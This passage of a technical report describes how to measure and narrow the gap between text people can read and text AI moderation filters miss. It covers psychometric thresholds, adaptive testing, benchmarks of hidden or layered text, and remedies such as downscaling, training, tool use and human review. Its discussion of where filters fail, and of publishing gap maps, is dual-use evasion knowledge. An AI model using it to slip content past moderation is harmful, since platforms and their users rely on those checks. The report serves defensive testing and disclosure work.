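| 4 | 90 | 0 |
| 6 | 176 | 1 |
| 8 | 192 | 6 |
| 12 | 196 | 71 |
| 16 | 195 | 160 |
| 24 | 197 | 194 |

A common choice for $F$ is the logistic curve. With letter height $h$ on a scale of octaves, it is

$$F(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\log_2 h - m)}}$$

where $m$ sets the curve's position and $k$ its steepness. Hardly anyone guesses a whole word by chance, so $\gamma = 0$. People missed 12 of the 600 words at the three largest heights, which suggests a lapse rate of 0.02, and for simplicity the filter gets the same value. The best fit is then $m = 2.04$ and $k = 4.0$ for people, and $m = 3.70$ and $k = 4.9$ for the filter.

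People reach 95 per cent where $0.98F = 0.95$, or $F = 0.969$. Solving for the height gives

$$\log_2 h = 2.04 + \frac{1}{4.0}\ln\frac{0.969}{0.031} = 2.90$$

which is 7.5 pixels. The same calculation for the filter at 50 per cent gives 13.1 pixels. The gap is therefore 5.6 pixels wide, or 0.80 octaves.

A standard approximation gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of 6.7 to 8.4 pixels for the human threshold and 12.7 to 13.5 pixels for the filter's. The interval for the gap between them is 4.6 to 6.5 pixels, or 0.64 to 0.97 octaves. Most of this uncertainty comes from the human threshold, even though people and the filter had the same number of trials. The human threshold lies on the flat upper part of the curve, where a small change in accuracy corresponds to a large change in letter height. It also depends on the lapse rate. If readers missed more than 5 per cent of even the largest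 words, no letter height would qualify as readable.

These intervals assume that every answer is independent. Schütt and colleagues explain that attention and skill fluctuate, so real data vary more than independent trials would, and the usual intervals are too narrow. If the human counts had twice the expected variance, the interval for the gap would widen to 0.57–1.04 octaves.

Computer simulation is another way to get an interval. *Stereoscopic Vision in the Absence of the Lateral Occipital Cortex* describes generating 10,000 artificial data sets from a fitted curve, analysing each like the original, and taking the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the estimates. This method also assumes that answers are independent. In a reading test, it is safer to build each artificial data set by drawing readers at random, with replacement, and including all of each reader's answers.

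The filter still misses words larger than 13.1 pixels. It missed a fifth of the words at 16 pixels, and the fitted curve reaches 95 per cent only at about 21. An operator who considers even a few missed posts serious could set the model's limit at 95 per cent instead of 50, and the gap would then run from 7.5 to about 21 pixels.

### Adaptive testing

Many of the 1,200 human answers in this example add little to the estimate of the threshold. Almost everyone reads letters 24 pixels high, for instance, so answers at that size mostly help to estimate lapses. Measuring a psychometric function accurately typically takes hundreds of trials (Jones, Kalwarowsky and colleagues, 2015, *Optimizing the rapid measurement of detection thresholds in infants*). An adaptive test needs fewer because it uses each answer to choose the next item.

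The best-known adaptive method is QUEST, which Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli introduced in 1983. It assumes that everything about the curve is known except its threshold $T$, and starts with a rough probability for each possible value. After each answer to an item at level $x$, it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$P_{\text{new}}(T) \propto P_{\text{old}}(T) \times \begin{cases} \psi_T(x) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 1 - \psi_T(x) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

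Suppose a reader's threshold is equally likely to be 4, 8 or 16 pixels, and the first word is 8 pixels high. If the reader's chance of reading it correctly is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 respectively, a correct answer changes the probabilities of the three thresholds to 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. The estimated threshold, averaged in octaves, falls from 8 pixels to about 5.5, and the next word appears near that size. A wrong answer would have raised the estimate by the same ratio.

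Kurzawski and colleagues used QUEST for their crowding survey and needed only 35 trials per threshold. They set the guess rate to one over the number of possible characters, allowed for accidental wrong responses on 1 per cent of trials, and took the steepness of the psychometric curve from two observers. *Processing of translational, radial and rotational optic flow in older adults* capped its tests at 64 trials because long sessions are hard for older people.

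This speed depends on the assumed curve. *Fitting the psychometric function* warns that experimenters often cannot justify the slope they assume, and that a wrong value can bias the threshold by an unknown amount. The bias matters more for a 95 per cent threshold than for one near the middle of the curve, because the tester needs the slope to calculate a high point from answers at lower levels. A tester could first measure the slope by running a fixed set of sizes with a few volunteers, then use QUEST with everyone else.

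QUEST is unnecessary for the model, because its answers are easy to collect. The model can transcribe every picture that any reader saw, and many more at each size.

### Several properties at once

The 29-condition noise experiment by Subramanian and colleagues shows what a complete grid costs for two properties, the frequency and strength of the noise. Each participant spent about an hour on 1,100 trials and received $20. That is affordable, but the number of conditions multiplies with each new property. Seven properties at six levels each make

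$$6^7 = 279{,}936$$

conditions. With 40 human answers for each, at the same pace and pay, the test would take about 10,000 hours and cost about $200,000. Typing words also takes longer than clicking on categories.

The obvious economy is to vary one property at a time and hold the rest at comfortable values. This needs only 42 conditions but can miss the gap entirely. Suppose a model's chance $p$ of reading a word follows

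$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 6 - 3a - 3b - 2ab$$

where $a$ is 1 for faint text and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is 1 for blurred text and 0 otherwise. The model reads 99.8 per cent of clear words and 95 per cent of words with either problem alone. Tested one at a time, both problems look minor. With both together, it reads 12 per cent. Without the last term, which represents an interaction between the two, it would still read only 50 per cent.

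Image properties also interact in human reading, as Kwon and Legge found with blur and contrast. If people can't read the faint, blurred words either, those words lie outside the gap region, so measuring the combination on the model alone would not show whether it falls in the gap.

Testing the properties in pairs is a reasonable compromise. Seven properties form 21 pairs, or 756 conditions at six levels each, which would take people about 27 hours to answer at the pace above. Testing pairs would miss a problem that appears only when three properties combine. More elaborate adaptive methods might help, and *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses* traces their development from measuring a single threshold to handling stimuli that vary in several dimensions. But few experimenters have tried the newer methods on people. *Empirical validation of QUEST+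 in PSE and JND estimations* found fewer than ten published studies with results from QUEST+, a successor to QUEST, and notes that simulated observers may not behave like real ones.

Another approach is to run the model on the whole grid and show people only the conditions it fails on. Conditions that the model reads well cannot be in the gap region, so human answers there would add nothing to the map. Some failures will be due to the particular words chosen, so researchers should retest the model with new words in those conditions before testing people.

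The human results also stay valid longer than the model's. After an upgrade, the operator can run the new model on the same pictures and compare its answers with the old human ones, as long as the audience's screens and habits have not changed much.

A threshold measured on simple text may not hold for ordinary pictures. Vohra and Xu used their printed codes to predict which large photographs a model could handle without enlargement, assuming that the relevant details were 16 pixels tall. For the Claude and Gemini models, the rule classed at least 96 per cent of the questions as answerable without enlargement, yet accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than when the models also received enlarged sections. The models had to answer questions about objects in the photographs, which is harder than reading a marked label. A filter's owner should check the map against a sample of real posts.

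### Making the comparison fair

Testing people and machines under different conditions can create a gap between them or hide one. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) re-examined one reported gap in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. An earlier team had cropped photographs and lowered their resolution until people could only just name the object. One more small reduction lowered human accuracy by 0.71, on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the accuracy of computer programs by only 0.14. The team concluded that people use features that the programs lack. Because those crops had been chosen at the limit of human recognition, Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a neural network's own accuracy to choose the crops. The network's accuracy then dropped by 0.99.

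A collection of images chosen because people could read them and a model could not will show a gap however good the model is in general. The test should present every item to both people and the model, including items that neither can read.

The gap depends on the screen, because the model's limit is in pixels and the reader's is in visual angle. Suppose the pictures in the letter-height example are 1,080 pixels wide. On a phone, such a picture might be 6.5 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres from the eye, so one pixel covers 0.0115 degrees. On a desktop monitor, it might be 28 centimetres wide and 60 centimetres from the eye, so one pixel covers 0.0248 degrees. If visual angle alone limits the readers, their threshold of 7.5 pixels becomes 13.0 on the phone and 6.0 on the monitor, while the filter's stays at 13.1. The gap is then about 7 pixels for desktop users and almost disappears for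 phone users, until they zoom in.

Laboratories avoid this problem by controlling the viewing conditions. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) describes 20 observers in a dark room, 1.2 metres from a calibrated display. This setup is good for measuring vision, but it does not match conditions such as reading a phone in daylight at a bus stop. An operator should test on the devices its audience uses, record the device, the displayed size and any zooming, and analyse results from phones and desktops separately.

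Viewing time is difficult to match because a model has none. In the human data used by *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, the display stayed visible until people answered. They were right about 98 per cent of the time, and difficulty showed in how long they took. The paper treats the number of tokens a model spends on reasoning as a rough counterpart to this time, and a single pass without reasoning as the closest match to a brief glimpse. The choice is simpler for a filter, which should be tested with the settings it uses in live operation. People should be tested both with a short exposure and with no time limit, since some of the audience will scroll past the text and others will stop to read it.

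Instructions can give one side an advantage, for example if only the people are told that a picture contains hidden words. İncidelen and colleagues told both their readers and their models not to guess. This is a good practice because two participants can see equally well but score differently if one guesses more often. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found that small changes of wording also matter, so a tester should use several prompts, including the one used in deployment, and report the range of scores.

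Multiple-choice questions lead to more guessing than transcription does. In the printed-code test, models hardly ever claimed to have read a code that was far too small to make out. But when the photographs no longer showed a detail needed to answer a multiple-choice question, the two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43 and 48 per cent of cases, even though "not enough detail" was an option. Vohra and Xu suspect the format is the cause, because a list of options always offers something plausible.

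Whole-word scores depend on word length. If each letter has an independent chance $q$ of being read correctly, a word of $n$ letters has a chance $q^n$. A score of 50 per cent therefore means that 87 per cent of letters were read correctly if the words have five letters, and 93 per cent if they have ten. The mix of word lengths should be the same at every level so that scores can be compared. Random codes are also useful alongside real words, because neither people nor models can complete them from memory.

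Human and machine answers should go through the same analysis. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) compared a model with people from an earlier experiment. That experiment had used a different rule for thresholds, so the paper first fitted new curves to the human answers, of the same type it used for the model.

Human readers need to know the script and resemble the audience in age, eyesight and fluency. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that very small print and brush-style lettering were hardest for most of its nine models, and unfamiliar lettering may also slow people who learned the script as adults. A clean, large version of every word serves as a control for both people and models.

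### What ten readers can establish

Several of the studies on layered and concealed text relied on ten readers. If all ten read a picture correctly, legibility is probably above 74 per cent, as calculated earlier. This is enough to show that many people can read the text, but showing that a picture meets a 95 per cent standard would take 59 readers without a mistake. If only 80 per cent of people could read the picture, ten readers chosen at random would still all succeed about one time in nine.

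One mistake in ten answers reduces the lower limit to 61 per cent. But ten readers will make at least one mistake 40 per cent of the time on a picture that just meets the 95 per cent standard, so a tester who discards every picture with a mistake will lose many good ones.

Averaging over many pictures gives a much more precise threshold, but only for the ten people tested. If readers' thresholds differ with a standard deviation of 0.25 octaves, the average of ten readers is uncertain by about 0.18 octaves either way as an estimate for all readers, even if each of the ten reads thousands of words. With 40 readers, the uncertainty falls to 0.08 octaves. Ten readers are therefore enough to confirm a gap of several octaves, but too few to confirm a gap of a tenth of an octave or to compare phones with desktops or younger readers with older ones.

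An average of 95 per cent is also ambiguous, because it could mean that everyone misses one word in 20 or that one reader in 20 can read nothing. Results for each reader would show which. Subramanian and colleagues defended their group of 14 by arguing that individual differences were very small, but they had also discarded participants who scored below 50 per cent on the pictures without noise, which makes a group more uniform. A tester can make the same argument only after looking at the differences between readers.

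### Predicting legibility without readers

Human answers are expensive to collect, but a model can be trained to predict them. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, did this for English words in which similar-looking characters replaced some of the letters. They showed people two altered versions of a word and asked which was more legible, with the options that both were equally legible or that neither was legible. They collected about 30,000 judgements from 150 people, after excluding 686 others who failed a first quality check.

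The best predictor, built on an OCR network, reached an F1 score of 0.91 at deciding whether a word was legible. Calling every word legible would have scored 0.68. The predictor scored 0.96 on words where all three annotators agreed and 0.85 where only two did. On words with more than 40 per cent of their letters replaced, it scored 0.73, although it had been trained on alterations of the same kind. It also picked the more legible of two versions 86 per cent of the time.

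These scores do not show that the predictor can replace human readers. It receives both the original word and the altered one, whereas a reader sees only the altered one. The annotators judged whether words were legible but did not type what they read, so someone could confidently misread a word and call it legible. Seth and colleagues excluded words shorter than four letters to avoid such misreadings, since an altered "man" might look like "ban". A yes-or-no judgement of legibility also does not show that 95 per cent of readers would read the word correctly.

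The greater danger is using the predictor on images unlike its training data. It learned from isolated words with substituted characters, so its scores don't indicate how well it would handle blur, tiny print or layered text. Its errors on such images might also resemble the filter's, because both use machine vision. An OCR-based predictor could label a picture illegible because machines can't read it, even though people can. The tester would then discard the picture and underestimate the gap.

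A predictor can still help decide which pictures to show people first. To check it, readers should also see a random sample of the pictures it rejected. If they can read none of 100 rejected pictures, probably fewer than 3 per cent of all the rejected pictures are readable. If they can read 20, the predictor is unsuitable for that kind of image.

### What to publish

A detailed map of a filter's gap region is useful both to people who want the filter to work and to people who want to evade it. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues recommend their contrast curves for diagnosing models and also note that the curves identify frequencies at which a model is vulnerable. The operator can use a map to decide which posts to send for human review, customers can use it to compare products, and outside researchers can use it to check whether a repair worked. Someone trying to evade the filter can use the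 same map to avoid trial and error.

Whether publishing the map does more good than harm depends on what it contains. Vohra and Xu released their test, every model's answers and their code. Their results concern plain print that becomes too small, and for some services the companies have already documented much of the cause. Publishing these results gives attackers little new information and helps many developers. Publishing exact thresholds for unusual lettering on a named, working filter is riskier, because a reader could use them to choose pictures that would get past it.

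Secrecy also has drawbacks. If no one else knows about a failure, the provider may not fix it, and operators who use the same model cannot protect themselves. Models from different companies share some failures, so a failure in one provider's model often affects other providers' models too.

Testers can reasonably publish coarse results and send the details to the affected provider. For example, they might report that a filter transcribed 60 per cent of a varied set of pictures that at least 95 per cent of people could read, along with the number of readers and their viewing conditions, but leave out the conditions that caused the failures. They would send the provider the images, prompts, settings and fitted curves, and agree on a date for a new test. If the failure comes from a model bought from another company, that company needs the details too. Testers can publish more once a repair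 has worked, or if the provider does nothing for a long time and other operators need a warning.

Even a coarse result, such as a broad statement that filters struggle with a certain style, gives an attacker somewhere to start. However, much of that information is already public for layered text, while operators still lack measurements of their own systems. Human thresholds for size, contrast and spacing are much safer to share in full because they do not reveal where any particular filter fails. Sharing them would also spare other testers the most expensive part of the work.

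## What narrows the gap and what it costs

A map of the gap region shows an operator where a filter fails but does not fix the filter. The easiest fix is to change the images the model receives, not the model itself.

### Viewing an image at several sizes

When software shrinks an image, it averages neighbouring pixels, and any pattern finer than the new pixels disappears. Suppose a poster shows the word "LIBRARY" in soft shading, with letters 80 pixels wide, over a background of leaves whose light and dark patches repeat every 4 pixels. The leaf pattern therefore has 20 cycles per letter. Shrinking the poster to one-eighth of its width makes each letter 10 pixels wide, which is enough for at most 5 cycles. The leaves merge into an even tone, but the letters keep far more than the 1.4 cycles that fast reading requires.

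A caption on the same poster, with letters 12 pixels wide, shrinks to 1.5 pixels, or 0.75 cycles, per letter. People need about 0.9 cycles per letter to identify 80% of lower-case letters, so neither people nor models could read much of the caption. The sharp text also vanished from the small images in DecoyBench. A filter should therefore check both the original and the small copy.

The best-known results for this remedy come from *SemVink*, in which Li and colleagues shrank pictures with hidden words or objects to between 32 and 128 pixels. The models then read about 97 per cent of the words on average, slightly less than the figure of over 99 per cent in the paper's summary. The team chose the range of sizes by testing five models on a single picture. On that picture, changing the brightness and contrast without shrinking almost never helped.

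Newer results are much less encouraging. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on *SemVink*'s 56 pictures with hidden words. With the pictures shrunk to one-eighth of their width, Gemini 3.1 Pro read 34 per cent, Claude Opus 5 read 20 per cent and GPT-6 Astra read 13 per cent. The two studies used different models, exact sizes and scoring, and it is not clear which explains the difference in results. Two people who were allowed to squint read only 36 per cent on average, so many of these pictures may lie outside the gap region.

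The main test by Peng and colleagues has a better human baseline. SquintBench contains 1,076 pictures, mostly profile photos, from a live moderation service. Six people transcribed them with a score of 98.6 out of 100, on a measure that gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. The models scored:

| Model | Original | One-eighth of the width | 40 by 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
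| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |

Models of GPT-6 Astra's generation evidently still read concealed text poorly. Shrinking the pictures helped Gemini and the Qwen models but not Claude or GPT, although smaller Claude and GPT models read the shrunken text in DecoyBench almost perfectly. Operators therefore need to test shrinking on their own model and on the kinds of pictures their users post.

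Peng and colleagues also tested why shrinking sometimes works. They held the input to Qwen3.5-9B at 64 visual tokens and removed more of the fine detail, which raised the model's score from 29.2 to 67.0. Raising the contrast alone had no effect. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from removing the competing detail, as contour dominance would predict.

Giving a model both copies at once has a cost. Qwen3.5-9B's score on SquintBench rose from 26.5 to 59.0, but its accuracy on questions about science diagrams fell from 86.7 to 52.4 per cent. An operator could avoid this loss by running a separate pass for each copy, at the price of more computing time and more false alarms. If each of three passes wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless images and their errors are unrelated, the filter as a whole flags

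$$1 - 0.99^3 = 0.030$$

or 3 per cent.

*Hate in Plain Sight* also doesn't report a false-alarm rate. When Qu and colleagues blurred each picture and then raised its contrast, the share of concealed hateful images that GPT-4o flagged rose from 3 to 70 per cent. For Q16, an open image classifier, the share rose from 21 to 82 per cent. All of these pictures were hateful, so a filter that flagged every blurred picture would have scored 100 per cent.

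Small print needs to be enlarged instead. Vohra and Xu gave models an overview of each large photograph together with up to nine sections cut from the original. GPT-6.1 Sol improved most, from 50.7 to 83.7 per cent accuracy, because OpenAI's default setting rejects very large photographs and the sections avoided those rejections. A filter should try again after such an error and never treat the image as safe because of it. Cutting up an image can also split a large word between sections, so the filter still needs the small copy as well.

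### Training on hard examples

Changing the picture does not fix the model's weakness. Training the model on many pictures of concealed text, paired with the correct transcriptions, can reduce it.

Li and colleagues trained the vision encoders of two small models on 1,500 posts from CamHarmTI, 500 in each style. Averaged over the three styles, the share of concealed words that Qwen2.5-VL-7B read rose from 25 to 88 per cent, and the share that LLaVA-1.5-7B read rose from 20 to 70 per cent. The language models were left unchanged, so better guessing is unlikely to explain the gains. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 63 points; the figure of about 56 given for it in the paper's summary is the average for the two models. Scores on a general test of vision and language hardly changed.

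The team then trained the early, middle and late layers of Qwen's encoder separately. Training only the early layers worked almost as well as training the whole encoder, and much better than training only the middle or late layers. Early layers respond to simple local features such as edges, so this also fits the idea that fine detail masks the letters. Peng and colleagues likewise found that most of the gain came from the encoder. Training only the language part of Qwen3.5-9B raised its SquintBench score from 26.5 to 29.3, while training only the encoder raised it to 71.1.

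A filter can learn to block more of these pictures without learning to read them. Li and colleagues, the team behind SmuggleBench, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on half of their harmful images and an equal number of harmless ones, then tested it on the rest:

| Percentage of images | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful images judged safe | 95.0 | 13.5 |
| Harmful images transcribed | 24.8 | 34.9 |
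| Harmless images flagged | 1.6 | 8.2 |

After training, the model flagged 86.5 per cent of the harmful images but correctly transcribed only 34.9 per cent, so it flagged more than half of them without reading them correctly. The team suspects that it had mostly learned what such images look like. A filter like this might block the cake-sale notice because of its small print. The model also flagged one in twelve harmless images. The paper does not describe choosing these to resemble the harmful ones in style, and the rate could be higher for harmless images that do.

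Qu and colleagues included such a control when they trained a classifier on about 3,000 pictures with hidden content. Half of the pictures hid something harmless, such as a digit or the word "apple". The best version was right 93.8 per cent of the time and, judging by its published scores, flagged about 7 per cent of the harmless pictures, so it must have learned more than the general look of a hidden message. But the hateful pictures contained only 62 different messages, most of which probably appeared in both the training and the test pictures. The classifier may have learned to recognise those messages but not to read new ones.

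Operators most need to know whether training carries over to unseen kinds of image. The training by Tu and colleagues hardly carried over, but Peng and colleagues had more success with a method that uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. The teacher receives the original picture, a shrunken version and the correct transcription, while the student receives only the original. As the student writes its answer, training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's.

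The student learned from computer-generated pictures but scored 88.6 on the real pictures in SquintBench, compared with 72.5 after ordinary training on correct answers. It also kept more of its other skills. Its score on questions about documents fell from 95.9 to 93.0, whereas ordinary training reduced that score to 64.7. On *SemVink*'s hidden words, the student improved from 2 to 45 per cent.

The method raised the score of Ministral 3-3B, a smaller model, only from 6.9 to 12.5, while ordinary training raised it to 48.1. Training Qwen3.5-9B brought no clear gain when the hidden strokes were mostly missing. SquintBench contains only pictures with hidden text, so it can't measure how often the trained model would invent text in an ordinary photograph.

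All of this transfer was between pictures that hide text in broad areas of light and dark. None of these studies tested, for example, whether a model trained on such pictures can read recombined characters. Training can also cause new mistakes on familiar material. In *Hawkeye*, a model trained on blurred footage stopped after the first line on one drinks carton and scored well below its untrained version. Adversarial training is unlikely to replace realistic examples, since it made ResNet-50 more sensitive to noise that people ignore.

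### Reasoning before the verdict

An operator can also ask a model to inspect the picture step by step before giving a verdict. On SmuggleBench, this lowered the share of hard-to-read images that Qwen3-VL 235B judged safe from 90.4 to 82.7 per cent. The share it transcribed rose only from 16.8 to 19.2 per cent, while the share of harmless images it flagged rose from 1.5 to 4.2 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore came from flagging more pictures rather than reading more words. For words hidden in scenes, the share judged safe stayed at 99 per cent.

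Most VLMs encode a picture once, as *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) points out, and then reason over a fixed set of visual tokens. If $W$ is the text in the picture, $V$ the encoder's output and $A$ the model's answer, then

$$I(W;A) \leq I(W;V)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose two photographs of a shop door, one with the word "open" and one with the word "closed", produced exactly the same numbers in the encoder. The model would then have no basis for answering differently, however long it reasoned.

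Encoders rarely lose everything, however. Peng and colleagues used probes on the encoder of Qwen3.5-9B, which earlier studies of layered text had not done. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.96 to 0.98 at telling whether a picture contained hidden text, but at best 0.72 at identifying a Chinese character and 0.61 at identifying a Latin letter. The encoder's output clearly showed that text was present but held only weak evidence of what it said. When the team told the probe where the characters were, the score for Chinese rose to 0.77, so some of the evidence was there but too scattered for the model to use. Reasoning helps mainly with text that the model has already recognised.

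### Cropping, enlarging and blurring with tools

The limit on reasoning disappears if the model can go back to the original picture. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VACoT*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to call simple tools while it answers. The tools can crop, resize, rotate or smooth the picture, among other changes. The encoder then processes the new picture, and the model continues with both views. People do something similar when they step back from a poster or hold a label up to their eyes.

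The model went from reading 4.5 per cent of *SemVink*'s hidden words to reading 74.1 per cent. On 100 difficult questions about text in pictures, its accuracy rose from 13 to 55 per cent, but fell to 22 per cent when the team barred it from using tools. Training also mattered. GPT-5 mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which lacked this training, gained only 10 points each when the team told them to alter the picture first. The training took about 4,600 GPU hours. It included synthetic hidden-text pictures, so the results are weak evidence of how well the model would read unfamiliar styles.

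The drop from 55 to 22 suggests that the altered pictures were useful, but banning tools also puts the model in a situation it had not trained for. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) found that a model did as well or better on ordinary visual tests when its tools returned text instead of image crops. Some of the benefit of tool training may therefore come from the training itself. A stricter test for hidden text would let the model call its tools but return the unaltered picture each time.

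Tools require less computation than sending every image through several passes if the model uses them only when necessary. Xu and colleagues report that their model answered 67 per cent of ordinary text questions without a tool, compared with 13 per cent of the difficult ones. Vohra and Xu had models name the relevant part of a photograph and then examine it enlarged. This used about 40 per cent as many image tokens as examining the full set of sections. Gemini was at least as accurate as with the full set, and Claude was within 2.5 points.

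These savings depend on the question, though. Asking about the colour of a car directs the model to the car, but a filter has to find a word that nobody has mentioned. If the model detects only a forest at first, nothing obvious would trigger a second look.

### Sending uncertain images to people

A filter can detect that an image contains text even if it can't read the text. The probes of Peng and colleagues suggest how such a filter might work. A small classifier first estimates from the encoder's output whether an image contains text. If it probably does, one or more reader models transcribe the image at several sizes. If they produce consistent text, the filter checks it. If they produce nothing or their answers conflict, a person reviews the image.

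Ordinary small print is readable only in the large copy, so its absence from the small one is no cause for alarm. Words that appear only in the small copy are more suspicious. Comparing the two copies would often catch layered text, which a comparison between models at full size would miss.

Replies that signal uncertainty can also help, but how much depends on the model. When a photograph no longer showed the necessary detail, Claude models gave a confident wrong answer in only 5 to 9 per cent of cases, far less often than Gemini models. Vohra and Xu could therefore send Claude enlarged sections only after an unsure reply, which came within 1.4 points of always sending them and used 62 to 70 per cent of the image tokens. On SquintBench, by contrast, Claude Opus 5 failed completely on 744 pictures, and none of its replies indicated that it could not read them. In 437 cases it returned an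 empty answer, which is also the correct answer for a picture without text, so the filter needs a separate text detector.

The probe scores come from matched, computer-made pictures, half of which contained text. Real posts include brickwork, foliage and patterned fabric, and almost none hide a message. If a share $\pi$ of images contains text that people can read and the filter can't, and the detector catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly selects a share $f$ of the others, the share of the review queue that contains such text is

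$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

Take an invented platform that receives 10 million images a day, of which one in 10,000 contains such text. The detector catches 90 per cent of these 1,000 images, and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each image in the queue:

| False-positive rate | Images to review per day | Share with unread text | Hours of review per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2% | 820,818 | 0.1% | 4,560 |
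| 1% | 100,890 | 0.9% | 560 |
| 0.1% | 10,899 | 8.3% | 61 |
| 0.01% | 1,900 | 47% | 11 |

The first row uses the false-positive rate of the trained model in SmuggleBench. The platform would need about 650 reviewers, each working seven hours a day, to find 900 images. Most of those images would be harmless, because people also hide names and jokes in pictures. If one in ten broke a rule, then at the 1 per cent rate a reviewer would see about 1,100 images for each violation.

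A second detector could shorten the queue. If it kept 90 per cent of the images with unread text and 10 per cent of the rest, and its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, the queue at the 1 per cent rate would fall from 100,890 images to 10,809. The platform would miss another 90 images with unread text. It could also review the images with the most expected views first.

Reviewers also need help seeing the hidden words. Even the annotators in the study by Qu and colleagues missed most of them at first glance, so a reviewer who sees only the original picture for a few seconds may approve an image that the detector correctly flagged. The review screen should therefore show a small or blurred copy beside the original.

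### Whether more human-like vision would be safer

If the gap exists because machines see differently from people, making them see more like people might close it. A model with a human-like frequency channel would ignore noise that readers ignore, and one that grouped shapes as people do might read text that current models miss. It also does little harm if a filter misses text that nobody in its audience can read.

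But human vision has limits that a filter shouldn't copy, such as crowding and the tendency to overlook concealed words. A filter that detected only what a person notices at first while scrolling through a feed would let through messages that more patient viewers find. It would also miss text that only models can read, which could influence another AI system that processes the same post.

People's ability to change their view of a picture seems worth copying. Machines with that ability may already read some things that people cannot. The model with tools read 74 per cent of *SemVink*'s hidden words, while the two human readers averaged 36 per cent, though the studies scored answers differently. A filter with this ability might flag marks that no viewer would notice, such as faint print showing through from the back of a scanned page. The operator could reduce these alarms by estimating legibility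 separately, after the filter has read the text.

Human review is also more useful when people and machines make different mistakes. If a filter's perception matched the reviewers' exactly, both would miss the same messages, and the review would add nothing.
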